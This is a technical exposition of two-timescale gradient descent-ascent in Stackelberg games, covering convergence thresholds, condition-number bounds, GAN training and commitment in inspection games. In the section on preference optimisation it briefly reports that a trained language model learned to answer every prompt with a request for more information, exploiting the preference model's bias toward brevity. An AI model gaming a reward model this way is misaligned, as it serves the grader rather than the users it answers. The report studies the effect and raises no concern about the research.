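```

in which the first player tries to keep away from the second while staying near zero, and the second tries to stay close to the first. There are two differential Stackelberg equilibria. The one at (0, 0) has τ* = 0.74 and the one at (π, π) has τ* = 1.35, so at equal rates only (0, 0) is stable. Training at equal rates from (2, −1) nevertheless failed to reach it. With ratios of 2, 5 and 10, training reached one of the two equilibria from every starting position they tried, but the ratio affected which one. From (1.9, −2.1) it went to (0, 0)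 at τ = 2 and to (π, π) at τ = 5 and τ = 10.

Both equilibria satisfy the theorem at all three of those ratios. If the leader prefers one, the theorem doesn't help the leader reach it.

The formula for τ* is also hard to use because it depends on A, B and C at the equilibrium, which training is supposed to find. Even if the equilibrium is known, Q has as many rows as the product of the two players' parameter counts, which is a trillion for two networks with a million parameters each. The formula is practical for small games and for classes of games whose second derivatives have a known structure. For other games, the theorem guarantees that a sufficient ratio exists but does not give its value.

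The threshold τ₀ for a bad point is just as hard to know in advance, so it is safer to test the signs of C and S at the point after training.

### Followers with flat directions

The theorems depend on the assumption that C has no zero eigenvalue. If C has a zero eigenvalue, the follower's objective is flat, to second order, in some direction. C then has no inverse, so the Schur complement is undefined, and the split into slow and fast eigenvalues fails.

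Consider f = −x² + xy. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent between all values of y. If the leader moves slightly away from zero, the follower can raise f by moving a little in the same direction, even if it must stay within a small distance of y = 0. For small enough moves, this gain exceeds the x² by which the leader's move lowers f. The origin is therefore a local Stackelberg equilibrium, although not a differential one. But the velocities are 2x − y for the leader and τx for the follower, so the eigenvalues add up to 2 for every τ. At least one of them therefore has a positive real part, and training moves away from this equilibrium at every ratio.

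Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, study such points in general. They introduce a restricted Schur complement, which is defined even when C has no inverse, and show that gradient descent-ascent with a large ratio avoids some of these equilibria. Their remedy is the extragradient method, in which both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from where they started. This damps the rotation between the players. In the example above, with γ₁ = 0.05 and τ = 100, each ordinary update multiplies the displacement by about 1.16 over the long run, while each extragradient update multiplies it by about 0.97, so the extragradient method stabilizes an equilibrium that ordinary training avoids at every ratio.

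The difference between the two cases holds generally. According to *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020), gradient algorithms can converge to local Stackelberg equilibria in the non-degenerate case but often fail to in the degenerate case.

How much this matters depends on how common flat followers are. Almost all zero-sum games have none at their local equilibria, but neural networks are not typical functions. Multiplying the weights entering a rectified-linear unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights leaving it by the same constant doesn't change what the network computes, so a follower built from such units has a flat direction for every active unit. These directions are fairly harmless, because moving along them changes neither the leader's gradient nor the game. The damage in f = −x² + xy comes from a direction that is flat for the follower but changes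 the leader's gradient.

Generative adversarial networks can have the damaging kind of flatness. In a toy example called the Dirac-GAN, the real data are all zero, the generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by ω. At the solution θ = ω = 0, A and C are both zero, as they are for f = xy, so raising τ only makes the players circle faster.

A penalty of μω²/2 on the discriminator sets C to −μ, which makes the solution a differential Stackelberg equilibrium that is stable at every ratio. Fiez and Ratliff prove that a penalty on the discriminator's gradient has the same effect in a broader class of generative adversarial networks, assuming, among other things, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Regularisation here adds the curvature that the theorems require, which no choice of ratio could provide.

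### Training that never settles

Making every bad critical point unstable does not force training to end at a good one. It may not end anywhere. Take

```
f  =  xy + ε ( y²/2 − y⁴/4 )
```

with a small positive ε. The only critical point is the origin, where the follower is at a minimum of its own objective, and it is unstable at every ratio. The smooth training path obeys the equation of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a system that settles into a cycle from every starting position except the origin itself. Both of the theorems by Fiez and Ratliff hold in this game. They just have no equilibrium to lead to.

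At a very large ratio, the follower stays at a local maximum near y = 1, so the leader lowers x. Once x falls below about −0.38ε, that maximum vanishes and the follower jumps to the one at negative y. The leader then raises x until the follower jumps back, and the cycle repeats. The Stackelberg solution has x = 0 and y = 1 or −1, but neither pair is a critical point, because the leader's gradient there is y, which is nonzero. The game 0.2xy − cos y has the same obstacle. Here the leader loses little by not reaching the solution, since x stays close to 0, but that is not guaranteed in other games.

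Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that the problem is not limited to gradient descent-ascent. They analyse a broad class of algorithms for zero-sum games. Encouragingly, these algorithms avoid unstable sets with probability 1 and converge to attractors of the underlying smooth system with probability arbitrarily close to 1. However, an attractor need not contain any critical point, and they give examples of such attractors in two-dimensional games that, like the one above, are almost bilinear.

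Fiez and Ratliff prove which critical points can attract training at large timescale ratios. They acknowledge that their theorems do not rule out cycles, so training may not approach a critical point at all.

### Global convergence when the follower is well behaved

For zero-sum games in general, *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (2022) reports that no earlier algorithm was guaranteed to reach a local min-max equilibrium, and proposes one that is. It assumes simultaneous play, so neither player is the leader. With a leader and a follower, stronger assumptions about the follower can give global guarantees.

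One option is to assume that the follower always finds a nearly best response over its whole strategy space. Jin and colleagues show that a leader who descends the gradient against such responses reaches points where φ, after slight smoothing, is nearly flat. The remaining error depends on how far the responses are from optimal. This result doesn't require concavity, but it assumes the follower can do the hard part, which is finding the global best response.

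The other option is to restrict the follower's objective. Suppose f is strongly concave in y, meaning that for some positive μ, its curvature in every direction of y is at most −μ at every x and y. The follower then has a single best response to each x, and gradient ascent always leads towards it. If the mixed derivative is also never larger than L, the best response changes by at most L/μ per unit change in x, and the earlier calculation with W = 2φ(x) − f(x, y) works everywhere instead of only near a critical point. If τ is larger than (L/μ)², W decreases along the whole path until both gradients are zero.

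That excludes cycles, because a cycle would return W to its starting value. If φ is bounded below, W cannot decrease without limit. A path that stays in a bounded region must therefore approach critical points. Among the non-degenerate critical points, only the differential Stackelberg equilibria are stable, by the same argument about the shape of W.

In *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2021) used reasoning of this kind to prove a theorem about discrete updates. They show that gradient descent-ascent with enough timescale separation converges to differential Stackelberg equilibria, however non-convex the leader's problem is. Their argument combines a function that decreases during training with a proof that training avoids unstable points from almost every initialization.

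Their result also covers followers that satisfy the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the follower's objective and its maximum. Such a follower may have several best responses, but its gradient is zero only at those, so it cannot stop anywhere else. The cycling game violates this condition because the follower's gradient is zero at x = 0 and y = 0, although moving to y = 1 or y = −1 would raise f by ε/4.

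## How large the ratio must be and what it costs

For a strongly concave follower, a ratio τ above (L/μ)² makes W fall along the whole training path, where L bounds the mixed derivative and μ is the follower's minimum curvature. Once τ has passed an equilibrium's threshold τ*, raising it further keeps that equilibrium stable, but an enormous ratio would make training take far too long.

### What a large ratio costs

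Lowering γ₁ or raising γ₂ increases the ratio τ = γ₂/γ₁. Lowering γ₁ makes the leader move less in each update. Raising γ₂ soon makes the follower overshoot its best response. If the follower's objective has curvature d, each update multiplies the follower's distance from its best response by |1 − γ₂d|, so the distance grows once γ₂ exceeds 2/d. Any further increase in the ratio has to come from lowering γ₁, which slows the leader.

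Example A (f = −x² + 3xy − y²/2), where the origin is stable for τ above 2, shows how much this matters. For each ratio, the table gives the leader's learning rate that makes training converge fastest, and the number of updates that then shrink a displacement tenfold in the long run:

| τ | Best γ₁ | Updates per tenfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.036 | 127 |
| 8 | 0.054 | 26 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 8 |
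| 32 | 0.067 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 13 |
| 1000 | 0.002 | 161 |

Just above the threshold the players spiral, and the spirals die out slowly. At very large ratios, the follower's limit forces γ₁ down in proportion to 1/τ, and the number of updates grows in proportion to τ. (The single update at τ = 32 is a fluke of a tiny quadratic game, in which the two eigenvalues nearly coincide.)

Raising the ratio by speeding up the follower also adds noise to the leader's gradient, because in practice players estimate their gradients from samples. If the follower's gradient estimates have variance σ² and the leader stands still, the follower keeps fluctuating around its best response with variance γ₂σ²/(d(2 − γ₂d)), which is roughly proportional to γ₂ for small rates. An error z in the follower's position changes the leader's gradient by Bz. In Example A, the fluctuations add a variance of about 0.5σ²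 to the leader's gradient at γ₂ = 0.1, and 9σ² at γ₂ = 1. Raising the ratio by slowing the leader has no such effect, since a slow leader averages over many of the fluctuations, but learning takes longer.

### Letting both rates shrink

With constant learning rates the fluctuations never go away. Two-timescale stochastic approximation removes them by shrinking both rates, the leader's faster than the follower's. Vivek Borkar published the standard theory in 1997. If aₖ and bₖ are the leader's and the follower's learning rates at update k, the conditions on them are

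```
Σ aₖ = ∞   and   Σ bₖ = ∞
Σ (aₖ² + bₖ²)  <  ∞
aₖ / bₖ  →  0
```

Because the sums of the rates are infinite, both players can move as far as they need to. The noise in update k has variance proportional to aₖ² for the leader and bₖ² for the follower, so if the squares have a finite sum, the total remaining noise tends to zero. The last condition makes the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's grow without bound.

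To see why the follower keeps up, suppose the leader is descending φ. Each update moves the best response by about aₖ|r′||φ′|, and the follower closes a fraction bₖd of the gap between its position and the best response. The two effects balance when

```
lag  ≈  (aₖ / bₖ) · |r′| |φ′| / d
```

which tends to zero along with aₖ/bₖ. The leader then performs noisy gradient descent on φ. For the convergence proof, one also has to assume that the players stay in a bounded region, that the follower would converge to r(x) if the leader stopped at x, and that r changes smoothly enough with x.

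*Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh, 2026) uses a schedule that meets all three conditions. The leader's rate falls like 1/k and the follower's like 1/k^(2/3), so the squared rates fall like 1/k² and 1/k^(4/3), which both have finite sums. The ratio grows with the cube root of k, reaching ten times its initial value after about a thousand updates and a hundred times after about a million. If φ is strongly convex, the leader's mean squared distance from its optimum falls at least as fast as 1/k^(2/3). In the paper's application, the leader is the hidden layers of a neural network and the follower is its final layer. Both minimise the same loss, so the game is not zero-sum, but the follower tracks its best response in the same way.

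For a non-convex φ, Zeng and colleagues use exponents of 3/5 and 2/5 instead. The follower's squared rates fall only like 1/k^(4/5), which has an infinite sum, so this schedule violates Borkar's condition on the noise. The guarantee is also weaker, because it bounds how close the best of the first k updates comes, on average, to a stationary point, but does not show where training ends up.

A ratio that grows without bound eventually passes the threshold τ* of any given equilibrium, so nobody has to know τ*. But the leader becomes very slow. Under the 1/k schedule, its learning rates from update 1,000 to update 1,000,000 add up to only about seven times its initial rate. Anyone who fixes the ratio instead has to choose its size.

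### The ratio needed near an equilibrium

The required ratio depends on how unevenly curved the game is, as measured by the condition number κ = L/μ. From here on, L bounds all the second derivatives of f, including the mixed ones, and μ is again the follower's least curvature. The condition number is large when the follower's objective is nearly flat in some direction. Since the follower's learning rate cannot be much above 1/L, the follower then needs about κ updates to close most of the gap to its best response in that direction.

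With one parameter per player, the threshold for a Stackelberg equilibrium was −a/d, which is at most κ because |a| is at most L and d is at least μ. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove a matching result for any number of parameters. A ratio of cκ, for any constant c above 1, is enough for gradient descent-ascent to converge locally to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

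They also show that no smaller ratio works for every game. Their counterexample is

```
f  =  −(L/2) x²  +  L x y  −  (μ/2) y²
```

which has a = −L and d = μ, so its threshold is exactly κ.

With the follower's rate set to 1/(4L) and the leader's to 1/(4τL), the leader in effect descends φ near the equilibrium, and each update removes a fraction of its remaining distance proportional to 1/τ. The number of updates needed is therefore proportional to the ratio τ. At τ = 2κ, it is about the same as for gradient descent on φ itself, even though the leader never computes φ or its slope. For κ = 100, the bound on the number of updates is 50 times larger at τ = κ² than at τ = 2κ.

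These bounds are for the worst game with a given κ. The smallest safe ratio does not always give the fastest convergence. Example A has L = 3 and μ = 1, so 2κ = 6, but training converges much faster at τ = 32.

### The ratio needed from any starting point

*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) gives a guarantee that does not require training to start near an equilibrium. When the follower's objective is strongly concave, the guarantee uses a follower rate of order 1/L and a leader rate of order 1/(κ²L), a ratio of order κ². Training then finds a point where the slope of φ is at most ε after on the order of κ²/ε² gradient evaluations with exact gradients, or κ³/ε⁴ with noisy ones.

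The calculation with W gave a ratio of the same order. By the lag formula, the follower's lag changes the leader's gradient by at most about κ²/τ times the slope of φ, so the leader reliably moves downhill on φ when τ is well above κ².

Near an equilibrium, the players can spiral in even if the leader sometimes moves uphill. The threshold −a/d does not depend on the interaction b, because the follower's curvature, multiplied by the ratio, only has to outweigh the leader's own negative curvature. A ratio of κ is enough.

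It was long unclear whether training from an arbitrary start needs a ratio of order κ² or whether the proofs required a larger ratio than necessary. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) settles this for followers that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If the fixed ratio is below a certain constant times κ², there is a game in this class in which the slope of φ stays above a fixed level at every update, even with exact gradients. A ratio of smaller order than κ² is therefore not guaranteed to work for every game in the class, although it may work well in a particular one.

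In the game Ha constructs, the leader's problem is simple. The leader has two parameters, u, and φ(u) is a positive multiple of |u|², with its minimum at zero. The difficulty is in the follower's five-parameter landscape. Ha starts from a bilinear game in which, at equal rates, the players circle forever. That game is outside the class because the follower could raise f without limit. Subtracting a quadratic term from the follower's objective fixes this but also damps the circling. Ha therefore adds another term that restores the circling, which the follower could always cancel by playing its best response. At equal rates, training that starts near the resulting orbit stays near it and never approaches the minimum of φ.

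To move this orbit from τ = 1 to a larger ratio, Ha stretches the follower's parameters by √τ, the substitution used earlier to rule out a universal ratio. Stretching divides the mixed derivative by √τ and the follower's curvature by τ. Since f is linear in u, the leader has no curvature of its own, so one can multiply f by √τ to restore the mixed derivative. The follower's curvature is then smaller than its original value by a factor of only √τ. So κ grows like √τ, and the orbit persists up to ratios of order κ².

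In the counterexample from Li and colleagues, by contrast, the instability comes from the leader's curvature. Stretching the follower's parameters doesn't shrink that curvature, so we can't rescale f, and κ must grow in proportion to τ. This is why a local failure requires a ratio below κ, while an orbit can persist at ratios up to order κ².

A local analysis cannot detect such an orbit. The local κ can also be smaller than the global κ, because it uses the curvature at the equilibrium instead of the worst curvature anywhere.

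Ha's result leaves open how large the ratio must be for strongly concave followers, which are a narrower class. The counterexample of Li and colleagues shows that the ratio must be at least κ for these followers, and κ² is enough. Neither result shows where the minimum lies between the two.

### Ratios above κ²

For ratios above order κ², Ha proves that the number of updates needed in the worst case is at least of order

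```
τ / ε²   +   κ⁴ σ² / ε⁴
```

leaving out factors that depend on L and on how far φ starts above its minimum. The first term is the cost of a slow leader. Ha obtains it from a game in which the leader has to walk down a long, even slope, and its small steps keep it there. This term grows in proportion to τ, so for κ = 100 it is a hundred times larger at τ = 1,000,000 than at τ = 10,000.

The noise term does not depend on τ. An error in the follower's gradient temporarily displaces the follower, which pushes the leader off course by an amount proportional to κ/τ, so a higher ratio makes each push smaller. Correcting the leader takes about τ/κ² times as long as the push lasted. But the slower leader also needs more or larger follower steps to move the same distance, and with well-chosen learning rates the two effects cancel. Raising the ratio beyond order κ² therefore only makes the bound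 worse. Since earlier proofs already achieve the bound at order κ², this is the best order for a fixed ratio over the whole class.

Even with the best ratio, gradient descent-ascent needs more updates in these games than Smoothed-AGDA, a variant that ties the leader to a slowly moving average of its past positions. Smoothed-AGDA needs on the order of κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. For κ = 100, the noise-free term is about 100 times smaller than for gradient descent-ascent, and the noise term is about 10,000 times smaller.

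Ha's bounds assume a fixed ratio and learning rates that never increase, so they do not apply to a schedule like Borkar's, in which the ratio grows during training.

### Several follower steps for each leader step

The follower can take several steps for each step by the leader instead of having a higher learning rate, as when a prover trains for a while against a fixed verifier. The two methods are nearly equivalent when the steps are small. In Example A, suppose γ₂ = 0.5 and the follower moves first in each round. In the long run, four rounds with one follower step each and γ₁ = 0.025 shrink a displacement to 0.28 of its size, while one round with four follower steps and γ₁ = 0.1 shrinks it to 0.27.

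Repeating the follower's step requires one leader gradient where unequal rates require four, which saves compute if the leader's gradients take a lot of it. Unequal rates cope better with noise, because four small leader steps average over four noisy gradients while one large step relies on a single one. Under both methods, the follower's limit of 2/d applies to each of its steps.

Nested-loop methods repeat the follower's step until it is close to its best response, and only then move the leader. This makes proofs easier because the leader's gradient is then close to the slope of φ. Lin and colleagues explain that with unequal rates the follower may be too far from its best response for that argument to work, so they had to analyse how the follower tracks a best response that moves slowly.

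When the follower's objective is concave but not strongly concave, the best nested-loop methods need on the order of 1/ε³ gradient evaluations, compared with 1/ε⁶ in the guarantee for unequal rates. For ε = 0.1, that is a thousand evaluations versus a million, ignoring constant factors. Some of this gap comes from other techniques the nested methods use, such as a penalty that keeps the leader near its current position while they solve the subproblem. The nested methods are also more complicated to implement.

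### Image generation

If a neural network has directions in which the follower's objective is flat, μ is zero and κ is infinite, so none of these bounds gives a usable number. In practice, people choose the ratio by trial and error, and they first did so on a large scale with generative adversarial networks.

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates, with the generator as the slow player, and used two-timescale stochastic approximation to prove convergence. They assume that the discriminator converges to a minimum of its loss for any fixed generator, and that the generator converges to a minimum for that discriminator.

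They call the resulting point a local Nash equilibrium, which is correct only if the generator is at a minimum with the discriminator held fixed. Two-timescale convergence does not guarantee this. In Example A, the origin is stable at large ratios but is not a Nash equilibrium.

The paper helped make unequal learning rates common in image generation. But replacing one shared rate with two different ones changes at least one player's rate as well as the ratio, so any improvement in the images may come from correcting a badly chosen rate rather than from the ratio. Separating the two explanations would require varying the ratio with the leader's rate held fixed, and again with the follower's held fixed.

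Fiez and Ratliff trained generative adversarial networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). They scored the results by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Their networks already had a gradient penalty on the discriminator. Timescale separation could improve the score and the stability of training, and the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty. However, the significant improvement they report comes from tuning the ratio together with the penalty and a moving average of the network's weights, so it does not measure the effect of the ratio alone.

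Example A shows why a larger penalty should reduce the ratio needed. Subtracting py²/2 from f raises the follower's curvature from 1 to 1 + p, so the threshold falls from 2 to 2/(1 + p). At p = 1 the threshold is 1, which corresponds to equal rates. But the penalty also makes the follower respond less, and the curvature of φ falls from 7 to 9/(1 + p) − 2, which is 2.5 at p = 1. Above p = 3.5 the origin is no longer a Stackelberg equilibrium. A penalty can thus replace some of the timescale separation, but it slows the leader and changes the game somewhat.

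It may also explain why many of these networks train well without any separation. Li and colleagues obtained good images from networks trained with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a learning rate of 0.001 for both players. They also cite evidence from Farnia and Ozdaglar that a smaller ratio can help the trained model generalise. A run with equal rates can show that they are sufficient in that setting, but showing that they are best would require runs at other ratios.

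### Preference optimisation with a leader and a follower

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. The leader writes an answer to a prompt, and the follower reads that answer and tries to write a better one. A model of human preferences compares the two. The leader tries to write answers that remain preferred after the follower's attempt. The game is zero-sum apart from penalties for drifting away from the original model.

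Their algorithm, StackelbergGDA, is gradient descent-ascent with a higher learning rate for the follower. They tested several ratios on two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model trained for 1,000 steps and the larger one for 2,000, on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated dialogues. The scores are the average rates, in percent, at which the preference model favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's on validation prompts:

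| Ratio | Leader, 0.5B | Follower, 0.5B | Leader, 1.5B | Follower, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| 2 | | | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| 3 | | | 77.1 | 80.3 |
| 4 | | | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 71.0 | 78.3 | | |

For the smaller model, a higher ratio hurts the leader, while the follower does best at 5. The best score in the table comes from the larger model at a ratio of 1, well ahead of that model's scores at other ratios. Pásztor and colleagues found that the model trained at this ratio had learned to answer every prompt with a short request for more information, which exploits the preference model's tendency to reward brevity and simplicity.

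These numbers provide little evidence about timescale separation, because the "ratio" in the experiments is the weight of the follower's loss relative to the leader's, not a ratio of learning rates. (Here κ denotes this weight, not the condition number.) To save memory, a single model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. Both losses change the same parameters at the same learning rate, so there is no slow player for a fast one to track. The optimiser, AdamW, also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so increasing the follower's weight mostly reduces the leader's share of each update.

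The comparison isolates the loss weight, but it has only one score per setting and no error bars, and the scores for the larger model jump up and down between 1 and 4. The scores also measure preference over the original model, whereas the leader's objective is to beat the follower, so a lower score does not mean that training ended further from a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Warming up the ratio

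*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses two models with separate learning rates to find mistakes in preference models. The leader writes an answer, the follower reads it and writes an alternative, and five preference models compare the two. The follower is trained to make the five disagree, and the leader is trained to prevent this.

They prove convergence for a simplified version that stores a separate probability for every possible answer. If both players have equally strong penalties for moving away from their original models, any ratio above 1 is enough, whatever the condition number. The follower in this game responds to the answer itself, and the best reply to a given answer stays the same when the leader changes how often it gives that answer, so r′ in the lag formula is zero. A higher ratio still reduces the error in the leader's gradient while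 the follower is learning, but the further reduction shrinks quickly as the ratio grows. One of their bounds on the leader's error contains the factor τ/(τ − 1), which is 1.67 at a ratio of 2.5 and 1.11 at a ratio of 10.

Language models lack this separation, because learning to reply to one answer changes the replies to others. Formenti and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training was very sensitive to the two learning rates and often became unstable. The usual remedy, starting with low learning rates and raising them gradually, did not solve the problem, so they also raise the ratio gradually. Over the first 50 of 500 steps, the leader's rate rises from 0.000001 to 0.000008 and the ratio from 1 to 2.5.

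Halfway through the warm-up, the ratio is 1.75 and the follower's learning rate is about 0.0000079, compared with about 0.0000113 under the same leader schedule and a constant ratio of 2.5. The method lowers both the ratio and the follower's learning rate early in training, and either change could be keeping training stable. The paper reports no comparison between runs with and without the ratio warm-up, so the only evidence that the warm-up helps is the preliminary experience that led to its use.

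Partly for stability, they chose the lowest target rate for the follower and the longest warm-up of those they tried. This fits the idea that a fast follower can destabilise training, but they do not report results for the other settings. These models were also trained with AdamW, so the ratio of 2.5 between their learning rates is not exactly the τ of the theorems, which assume plain gradient steps.

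One of the paper's controlled comparisons tests an infinite ratio by training a follower against a leader that never changes. It compares this follower with the one from the full game on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Under the test's more lenient marking, the follower from the full game satisfied every instruction in 35.1% of prompts, against 28.3% for the one trained against a frozen leader. Strict marking gives a similar gap. A frozen leader's answers may have weaknesses that a follower can exploit without learning to write good answers. The comparison favours letting the leader learn, but it does not show how fast the leader should learn, because the paper reports no scores for ratios between 2.5 and infinity.

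## What committing first is worth

A large timescale ratio slows training, so it matters how much the slow player gains by leading. In a zero-sum game, moving first is never better than moving second and can be worse. When the players' interests partly agree, committing first can benefit the leader greatly, provided that the follower knows about the commitment and responds to it.

### In a zero-sum game, leading never pays

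If x commits first, y responds by making f as large as possible, and the lowest value x can secure is min max f. If y commits first, x responds, and the value is max min f. Two lines prove that x, who wants f to be small, can never do better by going first:

```
min_x f(x, y′)  ≤  f(x′, y′)  ≤  max_y f(x′, y)        for all x′ and y′
max_y min_x f(x, y)  ≤  min_x max_y f(x, y)
```

The left side of the first line does not depend on x′, and the right side does not depend on y′. Choosing the y′ that maximises the left side and the x′ that minimises the right side gives the second line.

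If the game has a Nash equilibrium, the order of play makes no difference. At the equilibrium, f is at its maximum over y, so its value is at least min max f. It is also at its minimum over x, so its value is at most max min f. Since max min f is never greater than min max f, all three values are equal.

The leader's solution is still worth finding in a zero-sum game because, once x has reached it, f never exceeds min max f, whatever the opponent does. Jin and colleagues note that such a strategy always exists if f is continuous and both strategy sets are closed and bounded, whereas a Nash equilibrium may not exist under those conditions.

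Randomising removes the advantage of moving second in the game sin(x + y), whose value is 1 if x commits first and −1 if y does. Suppose x tosses a fair coin to choose between 0 and π, and y knows about the coin but not how it lands. Since sin(y) and sin(π + y) cancel, f averages zero whatever y does. y can randomise in the same way, so the value is now 0 whichever player commits first. A randomised strategy is called mixed, and one that picks a single action is called pure.

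The minimax theorem rules out such a gap when f is convex in x and concave in y, and both strategy sets are convex, closed and bounded. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) Mixed strategies over finitely many actions always meet these conditions, because averaging the probabilities averages the payoffs.

Games between neural networks need not meet the minimax theorem's conditions. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, find that a generative adversarial network violates two of them. Its weights are unbounded, but limiting their size fixes that. Its payoff is also not convex-concave in the weights, and this problem is intrinsic to neural networks. For example, renumbering a network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged, but averaging the weights from before and after usually gives a different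 and worse network. If the payoff were convex-concave, the average could not be worse.

Much of the trouble comes from describing the players by their weights. The payoff is concave in the discriminator's function and convex in the distribution of generated images. But the set of available functions is still not convex, because a network of the same size may be unable to compute the average of two networks' functions. Gidel and colleagues address this by using a single larger network to approximate the average. They prove an approximate minimax theorem for payoffs that are linear in each player's function or distribution. The order of play may therefore matter less for large networks than the shape of f in the weights suggests, although gradient training may not find the solutions that the theorem shows exist.

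### An inspection game

Now suppose that the players' interests partly agree. An inspector, whose job resembles a verifier's, decides whether to check a site. The inspected party decides whether to comply with an agreement or violate it. Both players want high payoffs, and each cell gives the inspector's payoff first:

| | Comply | Violate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| Check | −1, 0 | −4, −8 |

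No pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium. If the inspector never checks, the other side violates, which makes checking worthwhile. If the inspector always checks, the other side complies, which makes checking a waste. In the only Nash equilibrium both players randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. With p for the probability of a check and q for the probability of a violation, the conditions are

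```
2(1 − p) − 8p  =  0                 inspected party indifferent:   p = 0.2
−10q  =  −(1 − q) − 4q              inspector indifferent:         q = 1/7
```

The inspector's expected payoff is −10/7, or about −1.43.

If the inspector instead commits to p = 0.21 and the other side knows it, a violation has an expected payoff of 2 − 10 × 0.21 = −0.1. The other side therefore complies, and the inspector gets −0.21. By lowering p toward 0.2, the inspector can bring its payoff as close to −0.2 as it likes, a loss about a seventh as large as in the Nash equilibrium.

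The inspector checks about a fifth of the time in both cases. Without the commitment, full compliance cannot last, because an inspector who expected it would stop checking. The inspected party is no worse off under the commitment. It gets zero on average in both cases, because its occasional violations in the Nash equilibrium only break even. The inspector's gain comes entirely from avoiding those violations, which had no net benefit for anyone.

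### When a leader does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium

The general result comes from von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. It applies to two players who each have finitely many actions. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, and the follower sees the probabilities, but not the action drawn, before choosing a best response. If the follower has several best responses, the leader's payoff may depend on which one it picks, so a game can have a range of equilibrium payoffs for the leader. Compared with simultaneous play,

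```
lowest Nash payoff    ≤   lowest payoff as leader
highest Nash payoff   ≤   highest payoff as leader
```

The second inequality holds because the leader can commit to the strategy it plays in its best Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower uses in that equilibrium is a best response, and at least one of them gives the leader no less than its Nash payoff. The same argument works for continuous strategies if the follower's best response is unique.

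Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, describe when ties between the follower's best responses matter to the leader's payoff. A game is non-degenerate for the leader if none of the leader's mixed strategies has more pure best responses than actions it mixes. When the leader commits first in such a game, it has only one equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

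The inspection game shows why ties don't hurt the leader in a non-degenerate game. At p = 0.2, the inspected party is indifferent between complying and violating, and if it violated, the inspector would get −8.8. But the inspector can make compliance strictly better by raising p very slightly, and would then get almost −0.2. In equilibrium, the inspected party therefore has to comply at p = 0.2.

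In a degenerate game, the leader may have no such way to break a tie. Suppose two of the follower's actions always give the follower the same payoff, but one gives the leader 1 and the other gives the leader 0. No commitment by the leader can influence the choice between them. The leader can therefore count on only 0, although there is a Nash equilibrium in which the leader gets 1.

The leader also has to be able to commit to a mixed strategy. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) points out that the best pure commitment may be worse than a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, where the follower wins by matching the leader's coin, a leader who must name heads or tails always loses, but one who commits to a fair toss breaks even. In the inspection game, the best pure commitment is to check every time, which gives the inspector −1.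 That is better than the Nash equilibrium but much worse than the −0.2 from a mixed commitment.

Committing first does not always raise the leader's payoff above its Nash payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that it does in a non-degenerate game if both players use all their actions in the Nash equilibrium and the leader's Nash strategy is not the one with the best worst case. The inspection game meets these conditions, because the inspector's best worst case, −4, comes from always checking. Commitment gains nothing in some games that are not zero-sum but are equally antagonistic, in that a player who improves its own payoff by changing strategy never improves the other's. The inspection game is not one of these, because a party that switches to complying when the inspector checks improves both payoffs.

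With three or more players, most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions no longer hold.

### Inspectors as leaders

The idea that the inspector leads comes from arms control. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation modelled an inspector with fewer inspections than periods, and treated the game as zero-sum. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption, since even a detected violation is bad for the inspector, and let the inspector announce its mixed strategy in advance. The inspector leads because the inspected party has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to cheat. The theorem on leader payoffs does not determine which player leads.

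In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) applied the principle to inspections that can raise false alarms. Leadership was a standard part of the theory by 2002, when Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir published the handbook chapter *Inspection games*.

Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's model to several violations with different rewards. A small case shows how much leadership can achieve when inspections are limited. It has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. A successful violation gives the inspected party a payoff of 1 and the inspector −1. A detected violation ends the game and, in this example, gives the inspected party −1 and the inspector −0.5.

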